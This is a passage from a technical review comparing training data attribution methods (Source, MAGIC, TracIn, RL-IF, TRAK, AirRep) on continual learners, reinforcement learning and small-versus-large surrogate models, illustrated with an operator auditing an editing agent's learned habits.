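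A larger concern is how different these tasks are from a stream. They have one boundary, at a known time, and the network trains on each image many times, either before or after the boundary. The editing agent trains on each session once, and nothing marks where one segment should end and the next begin. Source averages over the positions an item could have had within a segment, instead of using its actual position. In a direction with a curvature of 0.1, with the same learning rate and number of updates as before, a session at the start of the segment keeps 37% of its effect by the end, and a session in the last update keeps all of it. Source assigns both the average, 63%.

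More segments would reduce this error but require more checkpoints. With C checkpoints, Source takes about C times as much computation as an influence function. A faster version averages the weights within each segment and needs only one influence function calculation per segment, but it was generally less accurate.

### Learners that haven't converged

Influence functions assume that a model has finished training, which a continual learner never does. Bae and colleagues tested this problem alone by training networks for only three passes over two datasets in which they had corrupted 30% of the labels or target values. Source predicted the effects of retraining best. TracIn predicted them better than influence functions did, although the reverse was true for networks trained nearly to convergence.

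Bae and colleagues also tested linear and logistic regression, where the exact optimum can be computed. At that optimum, influence functions predicted retraining accurately, even for the removal of a single item. When they stopped training after a few passes, Source predicted better than influence functions, but its lead shrank as they trained for longer. Influence functions are therefore accurate when their assumptions hold, at least in simple models, and stopping early makes them less accurate.

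The most detailed figures come from a single-stage task, in which a three-layer network classified small pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. These are the linear datamodeling scores when each subset contained half the data:

| Method | Scores from one run | Scores from ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
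| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Similarity search | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The first column matters more for a production system, which has only one training history. TRAK's score more than triples with ten runs, so an operator who read only the second column would greatly overestimate how well it works with one.

Hydra is an unrolling method that treats every Hessian as zero. It therefore assumes that the change a training item makes to the weights carries through all later updates unchanged. Hydra needs the weights from every update, yet it scored lower than TracIn, which used six checkpoints. Bae and colleagues conclude that approximating the Hessian accurately is important. On this evidence, an operator with limited storage would do better to keep a few checkpoints and estimate the Hessian at each than to keep the weights from every update and ignore the Hessian.

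Repeated retraining also scored single items badly. Bae and colleagues trained 512 networks on random halves of the data and scored each image by the difference in behaviour between the networks that had trained on it and those that hadn't. These scores had an LDS of only 0.11. With about 6,000 images and only 512 networks, chance differences in the rest of each training set probably outweighed the effect of any one image. An operator who can rerun the editing agent 500 times would therefore do better to test other methods' predictions about groups of sessions than to score 20,000 individual sessions.

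### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, the method from Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids Source's averages by computing the derivative of the final behaviour with respect to every item's weight exactly. It works backwards through training:

1. Compute the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the learner's final state, which includes the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights.
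2. Load the state and the batch from the previous update, and calculate how a small change in each item's weight at that update would have changed the behaviour. Add the result to the item's score.
3. Carry the gradient back through that update to the state before it, and repeat until the start of training.

If the learner trained on an item five times, the item's score is the sum of five contributions. The algorithm calculates each contribution separately, so an operator could get a score for every occurrence. This would suit a learner with a replay buffer, where the first lesson from a session and a later draw from the buffer may have quite different effects.

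The backward pass uses the states in reverse order. Storing them all would take too much memory for a large model, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the rest by rerunning parts of training. In practice, attributing one query takes three to five times as long as training the model. For a small image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one GPU, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and a standard influence-function method were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query. MAGIC loses this advantage when there are many queries, because each requires its own backward pass, while the other two methods take roughly the same time regardless of the number of queries.

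That limit matters less to an operator who wants to explain one behaviour. MAGIC accepts any behaviour that can be written as a single differentiable number, such as the agent's average log probability of asking a question across 300 risky edit requests. One backward pass would cover all 300. The smallest version of the editing agent trains in about six minutes, so estimating the effects of all 20,000 sessions should take 18 to 30 minutes.

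Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three learners, each trained on a fixed dataset with no change of task. On the classifier, as reported earlier, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96. They also trained an adapter on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, using about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, and predicted the model's loss on 32 exam questions after removing a random 1% of the examples. MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and the predictions were again near-perfect for small removals.

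This is the closest agreement with retraining in any of these experiments, but it depends on fixed random choices, small removals and smooth training, as described earlier. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimizer to keep the derivatives from becoming extremely large.

Another way to get smoothness is to train for a few hundred updates first and treat the result as the starting point. MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data in those updates. If the editing agent needed 300 such updates, nearly a quarter of its stream would be excluded from attribution.

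Earlier methods of this kind were limited to much smaller models. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model on which anyone had used exact unrolling by 2024 had 300,000 weights. Rege describes a family of trajectory-specific methods, which tie an item's influence to when the learner trained on it. Like MAGIC, these methods hold the later data fixed, so in a learner that gathers its own data they estimate log replay effects.

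On a surrogate, MAGIC could serve as a reference for other methods. It can't explain a production system's whole history, because it has to go back through all of it, using several times the compute of training. A single rerun with every random choice fixed measures one session's effect on that particular run, while reruns with different seeds are too noisy to measure it. An operator could check MAGIC against a few dozen of these fixed reruns and, if they agree, use its scores for the remaining sessions to see where Source or TracIn is inaccurate. Perhaps Source is accurate for recent sessions and poor for early ones, which a single LDS over random subsets would not show.

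### Learners that gather their own data

Hu and colleagues study proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then updates the policy several times on that batch. The researchers score each record (a single action with its situation and reward) with a version of TracIn that uses only that round's updates.

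Attributing effects beyond a single round is hard because actions are sampled randomly, and that step can't be differentiated directly. Hu and colleagues warn that the errors from ignoring the effect on later data could compound exponentially over many rounds.

Two kinds of evidence support their scores. The first is that the most harmful scores often went to records with an identifiable error. PPO estimates how much better each action was than the policy's usual choice. It uses this estimate, called the advantage, to decide whether to encourage the action. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice, Hu and colleagues compared these estimates with averages over many simulated continuations. Many of the records that their method scored as most harmful had an advantage with the wrong sign, so PPO was encouraging bad moves or discouraging good ones. For the editing agent, the equivalent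 would be a user who rejects a good edit.

Removing the records with the most negative scores also improved training. This test intervenes on the data, but it is easier to pass than the linear datamodeling score (LDS) test, because filtering helps if the method picks out records that do harm on balance, even if it gets their order and the size of their effects wrong.

Liu and colleagues extend attribution beyond the round. Their method, RL-IF, gets around the sampling problem by differentiating the probability of each action instead of the sampled action itself. Let $s_{t,j}$ be the shift in the learner's weights after update $j$ of round $t$, caused by counting one record slightly less. In every round after the one that contained the record, the shift follows

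$$s_{t,j} = (I - \eta H_{t,j})\, s_{t,j-1} + B_{t,j}\, s_{t,0}.$$

The first term is ordinary unrolling on fixed data. In the second, the matrix $B$ accounts for the change in the data. $B$ multiplies $s_{t,0}$, the shift at the start of the round, because the policy collected the batch then. Like MAGIC, RL-IF can be computed backwards, and one backward pass gives the scores of all the records.

Liu and colleagues' two-round test of recollection effects, described earlier, used two simulated robots, a four-legged one (Ant) and a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah). It also included TracIn and random scores as baselines. These are the LDS results:

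| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| RL-IF, both terms | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |
| RL-IF without the data term | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| Random scores | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on both robots, although TracIn's result on Ant is too uncertain to say by how much. The improvement seems to come from the calculation that carries the shift through later updates, since dropping the data term changed almost nothing. These results don't refute Hu and colleagues' warning about compounding errors, because two rounds are too few for errors to compound.

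The low scores may come partly from noise in the measured effects and partly from the optimizer, since the derivation assumes plain gradient descent but the experiments used Adam. RL-IF is also a first-order approximation, so it may fail for large removals even if everything else is right.

Short-term scores can also have the wrong sign. In a simulated moon-landing task, Liu and colleagues removed single records and measured the effect after different numbers of rounds. Two records that looked harmful at first were beneficial in the long run. A method that stops at the end of the round, as Hu and colleagues' does, would have marked them for deletion.

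Liu and colleagues then used RL-IF, without the data term, to filter training data. They trained for up to five rounds, scored all the records, deleted the worst, returned to the starting policy and trained again on the rest. On six simulated tasks, this matched the performance of standard training with over 40% less collected data on average, and it reached the highest peak reward on all six. On Ant, the peak was 1,643, compared with 862 for Hu and colleagues' filter and 734 for standard training.

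They also applied the filter to a language model with 2.7 billion weights, which they trained to produce less toxic text. The filter cut the time to reach a given level of toxicity by a factor of more than three on average. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a system like Composer, though an automatic classifier supplied the rewards instead of users.

The filter's second round of training reuses the recorded data, so these gains come from log replay, while the LDS on the robots comes from collecting data again. The gains also show only that deleting the chosen records helped, so an operator would learn little from them about how much of the agent's habit came from one group of users.

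### Comparing the results

| Method | Setting | Counterfactual tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Image classifiers trained in two stages | Retraining on random subsets of fixed data, averaged over 20 seeds | Ahead of influence functions, TRAK, TracIn and similarity search |
| Source | Image classifier, one stage | Retraining on random halves of fixed data, averaged over seeds | LDS of 0.46, against 0.30 for influence functions |
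| MAGIC | Classifier and language models, one stage | Repeating one run with the same random choices and 1% of the data removed | LDS of 0.96 (classifier) and 0.97 (Gemma-2B) |
| Hu and colleagues' local scores | Reinforcement learning, one round at a time | Removing the records with the most harmful scores | Training improved |
| RL-IF | Simulated robots, two rounds | Retraining with second-round data gathered anew | LDS of 0.19 and 0.22, against 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn |
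| RL-IF as a filter | Six simulated tasks and a language model | Retraining on the recorded data without the worst records | Faster training and higher rewards |

The scores in the last column come from studies with different designs, so they don't show that MAGIC is twice as good as Source or five times as good as RL-IF. Bae and colleagues and Ilyas and Engstrom both trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, but even there their tests differed. Bae and colleagues trained on subsets containing half the images and averaged the behaviour over 20 seeds, while Ilyas and Engstrom removed as little as 1% of the images from a single repeatable run. Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and influence functions but not with Source, so it is unknown how MAGIC and Source would rank on the same reruns.

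If the learner uses plain gradient descent, RL-IF without its data term computes essentially the same derivative as MAGIC, yet it scored about 0.2 and MAGIC scored about 0.96. Much of that difference probably comes from how they were tested. MAGIC's test repeated a run exactly on fixed data, while RL-IF's test let a randomly behaving robot collect new data after each removal.

Comparisons within a study are safer, and they mostly agree. TracIn lost to Source in Bae and colleagues' tests and to RL-IF in Liu and colleagues' tests, and both of the better methods estimate how later updates shrink or enlarge an item's effect. The order of TracIn and influence functions is less certain, because it reversed when training stopped early. For the editing agent, which trains on each session once and never converges, the two-stage and three-pass results are better guides than the FashionMNIST table,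 and they support starting with Source. None of these experiments retrained a learner on a long stream of single-pass updates, so how accurate Source's averages would be over 1,250 such updates is untested.

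## Do results from a small model hold for a larger or differently built one?

Suppose Source predicts retraining effects better than TracIn on the small editing agent, which has 160 million weights. A production model might have 1,000 times as many and might also store what it learns in a different place. Source would remain more accurate on that model only if the two methods' accuracy changed in similar ways with size and design. Most published studies measure something easier, such as whether small and large models respond alike to the same data, or whether attribution scores from a small model fit a large one.

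### Training small and large language models on the same data

In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to language models of several sizes. They found that the most influential training text was related to the query in more abstract ways in larger models, which suggested that a small model might be a poor guide to a large one. Their study estimated influence, while a later one trained models of different sizes on the same data and compared the results.

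In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of different sizes, the largest with 760 million weights, on each of ten datasets, including books, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. They measured every model's loss on six collections of test text. If data affect small and large models alike, a dataset that gives a small model a low loss should also give a large model a low loss.

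The loss of a model with 57 million weights closely tracked the large model's loss on most of the six tests. On four of them, it accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the large model's loss across datasets (an R² of 0.97 or more). The R² was 0.89 on the Pile, a broad collection of text, and 0.65 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The small model took 175 times less compute to train because it had 13 times fewer weights and trained on about 13 times less text. For a model with 40 million weights, which took 370 times less compute than the large one, the relation was weak on SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but remained strong on the other four tests.

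A small model can be informative even if it is bad at the task. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how a passage continues, some of the small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still followed those of the large model. This is probably because loss reflects small shifts in probability that don't change which answer the model picks. So the editing agent may be useful even if it edits badly, as long as the operator measures the log probability of a question and not only how often the agent asks one.

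The SQuAD result deserves more attention than the other five. Khaddaj and colleagues chose four of the ten datasets specifically for their effect on SQuAD, and the two model sizes agreed least there. An operator who wants to explain one habit is also asking about particular data and a particular behaviour. Ten datasets are also too few to measure a moderate relation well. An R² of 0.65 is a correlation of 0.81, and with ten points the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.36 and 0.95. Small removals might show less agreement, because replacing all of a model's training text is a much larger change than deleting 200 sessions.

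### Attribution scores from smaller networks

Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores on networks of different widths, then used the scores to predict the losses of the widest network when it was trained on random subsets. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, scores from the widest network itself reached an LDS of 0.21. Scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller still reached at least 0.19. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, the LDS fell sharply only for networks more than 1,000 times smaller than the target. (The caption to these results gives the datasets as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the text and the labels on the plots agree on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.)

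The small change in scores is encouraging, but the scores were low to begin with. TRAK may capture only a coarse part of each image's influence, such as that pictures of great white sharks help a network recognise great white sharks, and networks of every size probably share that part. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate method might depend on model size differently.

An LDS this low may not even require a trained network. Zhang and colleagues computed TRAK scores with GPT-2 before fine-tuning it, and used them to predict the effects of fine-tuning on different subsets of Wikipedia text. The LDS was 0.182, compared with 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model. On smaller tasks, even networks with random weights gave TRAK scores that predicted better than chance. The gradients of a random network reflect which items that architecture processes similarly, but not the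 order in which a learner was trained on them.

This suggests a low-compute baseline for the editing agent. The operator can score all 20,000 sessions using the agent's weights from before the first session. If Source does no better using checkpoints from the whole run, then accounting for the agent's history has not improved the scores.

Small models were less reliable when Khaddaj and colleagues used attribution to choose training data for a language model. They scored the data with models of 125 million to 760 million weights, selected the best-scoring part, and trained a 760-million-weight model on it. Scoring models of every size selected data that beat a random choice, but the advantage began to shrink when the scoring model used about a quarter of the target model's compute. In the image experiments, a far larger gap had made little difference. This discrepancy may be partly due to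 the test rather than the type of model, because choosing data depends on the top-ranked examples, while the LDS depends on sums over random subsets.

### When the learning rate reverses a result

A small copy usually needs its own learning rate, and the rate chosen can change an experiment's outcome. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 recipes for preparing a language model's training text. The recipes differed in their mix of sources, their quality filters and how strictly they removed repeated text. They tested whether a small model would rank the recipes in the same order as a larger one whose training settings had been tuned separately for each recipe.

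A small version of GPT-2, with 125 million weights, reached a lower loss on the public dataset DCLM than on a variant with stricter removal of repeated text. When Wang, Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate slightly, the loss was lower on the variant.

They explain this by looking at a single update. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss, $v$ the gradient of the loss on test text, and $H$ the Hessian of the test loss. An update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the test loss by approximately

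$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\, v^\top g + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g.$$

The first-order term, $-\eta\, v^\top g$, measures how closely the weight changes that reduce loss on the training data match those that reduce loss on the test text. The second-order term corrects for curvature. If the loss curves upwards along the step, a long step reduces the loss by less than the gradient alone predicts. Because this term grows with the square of the learning rate, it is negligible at very small rates but can determine which of two recipes ranks higher at ordinary ones.

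For example, suppose that $v^\top g$ is 1.0 for recipe A and 0.8 for recipe B, and that $g^\top H g$ is 300 for A and 100 for B. At a learning rate of 0.001, an update reduces the test loss by 0.00085 with A and 0.00075 with B, so A looks better. The two are equal at 0.002, and at 0.003 the reductions are 0.00165 with A and 0.00195 with B, so B looks better.

Wang, Wu and colleagues found that at the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and large models' orderings was below 0.75. When they cut the small models' learning rates to below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model. In the best-documented case, which compared the small GPT-2 with a different model of 1 billion weights, the correlation exceeded 0.95. The paper gives two values for the learning rate in that case, 30 times and 300 times lower than usual. Other settings, such as the batch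 size, had less effect on the order.

If a data team picks the top recipe from small runs at the usual learning rate, the large model's loss could be more than 0.25 higher than with the best recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend training small models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual rate. They also prove a version of the result for random-feature models, in which only the last layer learns.

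### What a tiny learning rate would hide

An operator should be reluctant to follow this advice, which suits the data team's aim of learning how well a recipe could do with the best settings. The operator wants to know what certain sessions did under the settings that production used, so the answer should include any second-order effects that shaped the production model.

A tiny learning rate would probably make attribution on a surrogate too easy, though this is an inference, because Wang, Wu and colleagues did not test attribution methods. In the earlier example of Source's approximation, only 0.005% of a change in the weights survived 100 later updates in a direction where the curvature $\sigma$ was 1. With a learning rate 100 times lower, 90% would survive. TracIn ignores what later training erases, which would be harmless when so little is erased. The surrogate could therefore make TracIn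 look as good as Source even if Source were much better in production.

A tiny learning rate would also weaken the learner's influence on its own data. An agent whose weights barely change writes nearly the same replies in its thousandth session as in its first, so what it learns early hardly affects what users do later. In Rege's bandit, the gap between log replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the step size, faster than the effect itself does. Composer's drift towards asking questions might never appear in such a surrogate.

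Copying the production learning rate doesn't solve the problem either, because the survival fraction also depends on the number of later updates and the curvature. If production makes 12,500 updates and the surrogate makes 1,250, an item from the first day loses far less of its effect in the surrogate, even with the same learning rate and curvature. Raising the surrogate's learning rate tenfold would in theory offset the smaller number of updates, but it could make training unstable. Under plain gradient descent, weights diverge in any direction where $\eta\sigma$ exceeds 2.

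Khaddaj and colleagues mention µP, a scheme for setting up networks so that good training settings for a narrow one also suit a wide one. It can help the operator choose a sensible learning rate for a narrow copy, but it doesn't correct for a shorter stream. The operator can check more directly by measuring how quickly the effect of a batch of sessions fades in the surrogate, and by repeating the comparison of methods at several learning rates. If Source leads at one rate and TracIn at another, the result depends on the learning rate, and the operator needs to find out which rate better imitates production.

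Wang, Wu and colleagues limit their claims to a single pass over the training data. They list curriculum learning, which means training on data in a deliberate order, as an open problem for small-scale experiments. A stream of user sessions also has an order, though not a deliberate one.

### Networks with different designs

The main target in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 5 million weights that learned to tell cats from dogs. They trained other networks on the same 5,000 photographs, computed TRAK scores from each, and used them to predict how ResNet-9 would behave after training on 50 random subsets. They also trained a second version of each network to imitate ResNet-9's outputs, a technique called distillation.

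| Network that supplied the scores | Size relative to the target | LDS | LDS with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, same design | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| ResNet-9, narrower | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| ResNet-9, deeper | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.066 |

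Design mattered far more than size. The deeper ResNet-9 has almost the same number of weights as ResNet-18 but scored nearly three times as high. TinyResNet, a cut-down ResNet-9 with under 2% of the target's weights, scored twice as high as ResNet-18.

It is therefore reasonable to choose a stand-in from the target's architecture family, although "family" is a loose term. In the table, the plain convolutional network did better than ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 shares ResNet-9's kind of building blocks, including shortcuts that carry a signal past a group of layers, and the plain network has no such shortcuts. The cause could be the way the networks were trained, because Zhang and colleagues gave all of them 20 passes over the data and used the same TRAK settings. Experiments by Wang, Deng and colleagues showed that the best settings and number of passes can vary between networks. An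 operator can't assume that two models will behave alike just because both are transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

A larger stand-in is not always safer. For a six-layer music generator, attribution scores from a three-layer version reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.448, close to the 0.458 reached with the generator's own six-layer design, while a nine-layer version reached only 0.287. For GPT-2, a model two-thirds its size did almost as well as GPT-2 itself (0.165 against 0.169). A model with 3% of GPT-2's weights reached 0.104, but it had also been pretrained on different text, a collection of simple stories.

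Distillation brought the networks' outputs closer to the target's but hardly changed the LDS. The largest gain in the table is 0.029, and three of the seven networks scored slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues point out that two networks can give similar outputs while their gradients for the same item differ greatly, and attribution relies on the gradients.

If an operator adjusted the editing agent until it asked questions as often as Composer does on the same kinds of request, the match would be weak evidence that attribution methods work equally well on both. Comparing outputs is the most obvious way to check a surrogate, but it would be more useful to compare properties of the training process, such as how quickly the effects of old sessions fade and how much two sessions' gradients overlap.

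All of these figures describe proxies. This kind of mismatch matters less for a surrogate, because the operator never applies its scores to production. A model's design can still affect the method's accuracy, for instance by making the Hessian harder to approximate, but the table doesn't measure that.

### Embedding tables, adapters and external memories

Production systems also differ in where they store what they learn, and a surrogate that stores it in a different place from the production system could make the wrong attribution method look best. The clearest example is a recommender with an embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each user and each video. A simple version predicts how much a user will like a video by multiplying each number in the user's row by the matching number in the video's row and adding up the results.

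If Ana watches a cooking video, training changes her row and the video's row. When Ben watches the same video the next day, the change to his row depends on the video's row, which Ana's session has altered. Ana's session therefore slightly changes Ben's predicted interest in a gardening video.

TracIn would give Ana's session a score of zero for that prediction. Her session has gradients only for her own row and the cooking video's, while the prediction depends only on Ben's row and the gardening video's, so the two gradients don't overlap. Unrolling can find the effect because it follows the change through Ben's update. Influence functions can find it only if their Hessian approximation keeps the terms that link different rows.

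When all users share the same weights in a surrogate, almost any two sessions have overlapping gradients. TracIn might do well on such a surrogate but miss many of the indirect effects in production. A small recommender for testing attribution should therefore include an embedding table, with a realistic number of viewers per video. Real recommenders usually have shared layers too, which would give TracIn some overlap to detect, so the experiment needs to measure how large the problem is.

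Adapters raise a milder version of the same issue. Because an adapter has few weights, a good approximation of its Hessian is easier to compute. MAGIC's near-perfect predictions for Gemma-2B came from an adapter, so they give no direct evidence about a system like Composer, whose training adjusts all its weights. A surrogate should therefore use an adapter only if the production system does.

Attribution to an external memory is easier to test because the operator can use the production system itself. To measure a stored note's direct effect on a reply, the operator deletes the note, reruns the same request, and compares replies with and without the note over enough samples to average out chance. This takes no retraining, so the operator doesn't need a surrogate to find out which attribution method best predicts the direct effect.

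The note may also have had indirect effects. If it led the agent to ask a question last month, the user's answer may have become another note, or part of the training data for the next version. Deleting the original note today would not remove either one. To measure these indirect effects, the operator has to rerun the history, which still requires a surrogate with both a memory and trainable weights.

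### Does the order of the methods survive?

Khaddaj and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used TRAK for nearly all their tests of attribution across models. Zhang and colleagues compared four methods, but only on networks with random weights. The other results show how well TRAK scores fit a different network, but not whether Source, TracIn or influence functions would rank in the same order on both networks, which an operator needs to know to choose a method.

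A comparison by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, comes closer. It scored several methods against retraining on language models of the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. It also introduced a new method, AirRep, that learns from the results of retraining a small model:

1. Fine-tune the model with 0.5 billion weights on thousands of small random subsets of the data, and record its loss on held-out examples each time.
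2. Train a separate text-reading network to predict, for any two subsets, which one led to the lower loss on a given example. Ignore pairs with nearly equal losses, since chance could have decided their order.
3. Use this network to score new training data, including data for larger models.

On the smallest model, the methods had these linear datamodeling scores on four datasets of instructions and conversations. LoGra is a version of influence functions that compresses each item's gradient into a shorter list of numbers. LESS compares gradients computed on an adapter.

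| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 |
| LoGra, 18,432 numbers per item | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 |
| LESS | 0.164 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.256 |
| TracIn | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| LoGra, 1,152 numbers per item | 0.133 | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.248 |
| Text similarity (GTE-Small) | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 |

The ranking of attribution methods depends on the data even when the model stays the same. Text similarity is almost useless on three datasets, but on SafeRLHF, which contains safe and unsafe replies, it ties with the better version of LoGra and easily beats TracIn. The ranking also depends on the settings. On FLAN, LoGra beats TracIn with the longer lists but loses to it with the shorter ones. An operator who saw the ranking change between a small and a large model would have to rule out differences in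 data and settings before attributing the change to size.

Sun and colleagues trained the AirRep network using only the smallest model, then applied it unchanged to the larger ones. On FLAN, it predicted the effects of retraining models with up to 7 billion weights about as well as the best gradient-based methods did. This is the most direct evidence here that results from retraining a small model can help with a larger one. However, it covers only one model family, a 14-fold range of sizes, and short fine-tuning runs on fixed data. AirRep also uses only the text of an item, so it would give two identical sessions the same score even if the agent had learned from one on its first day and the other on its last.

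*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) proposes giving some parts of a network more weight than others when comparing gradients. The weighted scores beat the unweighted ones on a model with 8 billion parameters, as they had on smaller models. But the test on the larger model trained the finished model for one more step on only the top-ranked training example for each query, then measured how much more probable the query became. This measures the example's effect on the finished model. In a continual learner, the same example may have had a different effect when the model first trained on it, and later training may have erased that effect.

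How much the methods agree with each other is another kind of evidence. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, applied 12 methods to seven language models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, fine-tuning an adapter for each model on each of five datasets. They grouped the methods by how closely their results matched, and the groups stayed much the same across models and datasets. The results of gradient-based methods usually had little in common with those of text similarity.

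If two methods rank the training data almost identically on both the small and the large model, they must be about equally accurate on each, so the choice between them hardly matters. When two methods disagree, as gradients and text similarity do, we can't tell from the comparison which is right on either model, because Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain anything to check.

One of their measures is also too loose for an operator's purposes. It takes random pairs of training documents and checks whether one method's scores predict which document another method ranks higher. The test fits a new weight for every query, and this weight can be negative, so a method that always reversed the order would count as a perfect predictor. By this measure, influence functions and simpler gradient comparisons agreed well, even though the rank correlation between them was negligible. An operator who confused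 the two orders could delete the sessions that were suppressing a habit.

In Bae and colleagues' two-stage tests, Source came first both on a small three-layer network and on ResNet-50, which is much larger and built quite differently. The tests also used different images and training schedules. These differences make it less likely that Source's lead depended on one particular setup, although neither test closely resembled a stream.

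Another limitation is that the largest model in each of these language studies had only 13 to 34 times as many weights as the smallest, while a production model with 160 billion weights has 1,000 times as many as the editing agent. An operator can at least look for a trend by building the agent at 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights and scoring every method at each size. At the speeds X recorded, 500 training runs at all three sizes would take about 30 days on one GPU, or three days on ten. If Source and TracIn swap ranks within that 18-fold range, the small agent is a poor basis for choosing between them. If Source's lead stays steady or grows, the operator has some reason to expect it to continue at larger sizes, though most of the range up to the production model remains untested.

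## Do the results hold when the data and the learner keep changing?

A surrogate of the right size and design can still give an operator misleading results if its data stream is too short or changes too little. The editing agent makes 1,250 updates, while a production learner may run for years as its customers change languages, tools and tastes. Each of the changes below can alter how much an old session still affects the learner.

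| What changes | Example for the editing agent | What a short run could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Requests move from Python to Rust | Old Python sessions that matter again when Python requests return |
| The desired response | Users who wanted immediate edits begin to want a plan first | Old sessions that taught the right reply and now encourage the wrong one |
| The learner | It forgets early lessons, or learns less from new ones | Changes that take more updates than the run contains |
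| The users | Programmers tired of questions start writing longer requests | Reactions that build up over weeks |

The last row covers the feedback that recollection includes and log replay leaves out. Even recollection captures only feedback that occurs during the run. None of the experiments in this section provide evidence about this feedback, because their data don't change in response to the learner.

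### Why the length of the run matters

Suppose every later update shrinks an item's effect by 1%. After $n$ updates, a fraction $0.99^n$ remains, which is 37% after 100 updates and 0.004% after 1,000. An early session that started with three times the effect of a recent one would still have 1.1 times the recent session's effect after 100 updates, but almost no effect after 1,000. A surrogate run with few updates can therefore rank old data too high and, as a tiny learning rate also can, make TracIn look more accurate than it would be in production.

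Real forgetting probably doesn't happen at a constant rate. In *FOREVER* (2026), a language model with 0.6 billion weights forgot earlier tasks more slowly as it continued training on new ones. Its loss on the old tasks rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps, 0.0018 over the next 60, and 0.0010 over the 60 after that.

The decay of an item's effect could slow in the same way if part of the effect lay in sharply curved directions and the rest in flat ones. Suppose half of the effect shrinks by 5% per update and the other half by 0.1%. After 100 updates, 46% remains. After 1,000 updates, 18% remains, but an operator who extrapolated from the first 100 at a constant rate would predict 0.04%. So a short run can also lead the operator to overestimate how much the effect of old data will fade. Measuring the effect at several delays, up to the longest practical one, is safer than extrapolating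 from the first few.

Some early items have lasting effects. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, used a form of unrolling to estimate how much each batch had affected the final weights of the language model Pythia-410M. The estimates started very high, soon dropped and stayed low for a long stretch, then rose steadily towards the end. The first batches lost much of their influence as training went on, but their gradients had been so large that they still had more influence than many later batches.

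Their method also shows why age alone doesn't determine how much an effect fades. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of item $i$ when the model trained on it, $\eta_i$ the learning rate at that step, and $v_i$ the item's estimated lasting effect on the weights. Then

$$v_i = \eta_i\, g_i - \eta_i \sum_{j\ \text{later}} \big(g_j^\top g_i\big)\, v_j.$$

Each later item cancels part of the earlier one's effect, and cancels more if their gradients overlap. An early text about quantum computing loses more influence if many similar texts follow, because the model would have learned the subject from them anyway. For the editing agent, this suggests that a shift from Python to Rust could preserve the influence of old Python sessions on how the agent handles Python, since few new Python sessions would follow.

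Wang, Song and colleagues retrained only a small network that recognizes handwritten digits to check the method, and its estimates there correlated well with measured leave-one-out effects. The curve for Pythia-410M is an estimate that they did not check by retraining, but it has some indirect support. Choosing training data carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 improved the model nearly as much as choosing carefully throughout.

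The early peak is probably due in large part to starting from random weights. A deployed agent has usually had extensive training before it learns from its first user, so the surrogate should start from a pretrained model too. Otherwise, its first few sessions might matter more than any session does in production.

### Forgotten behaviour and surviving traces

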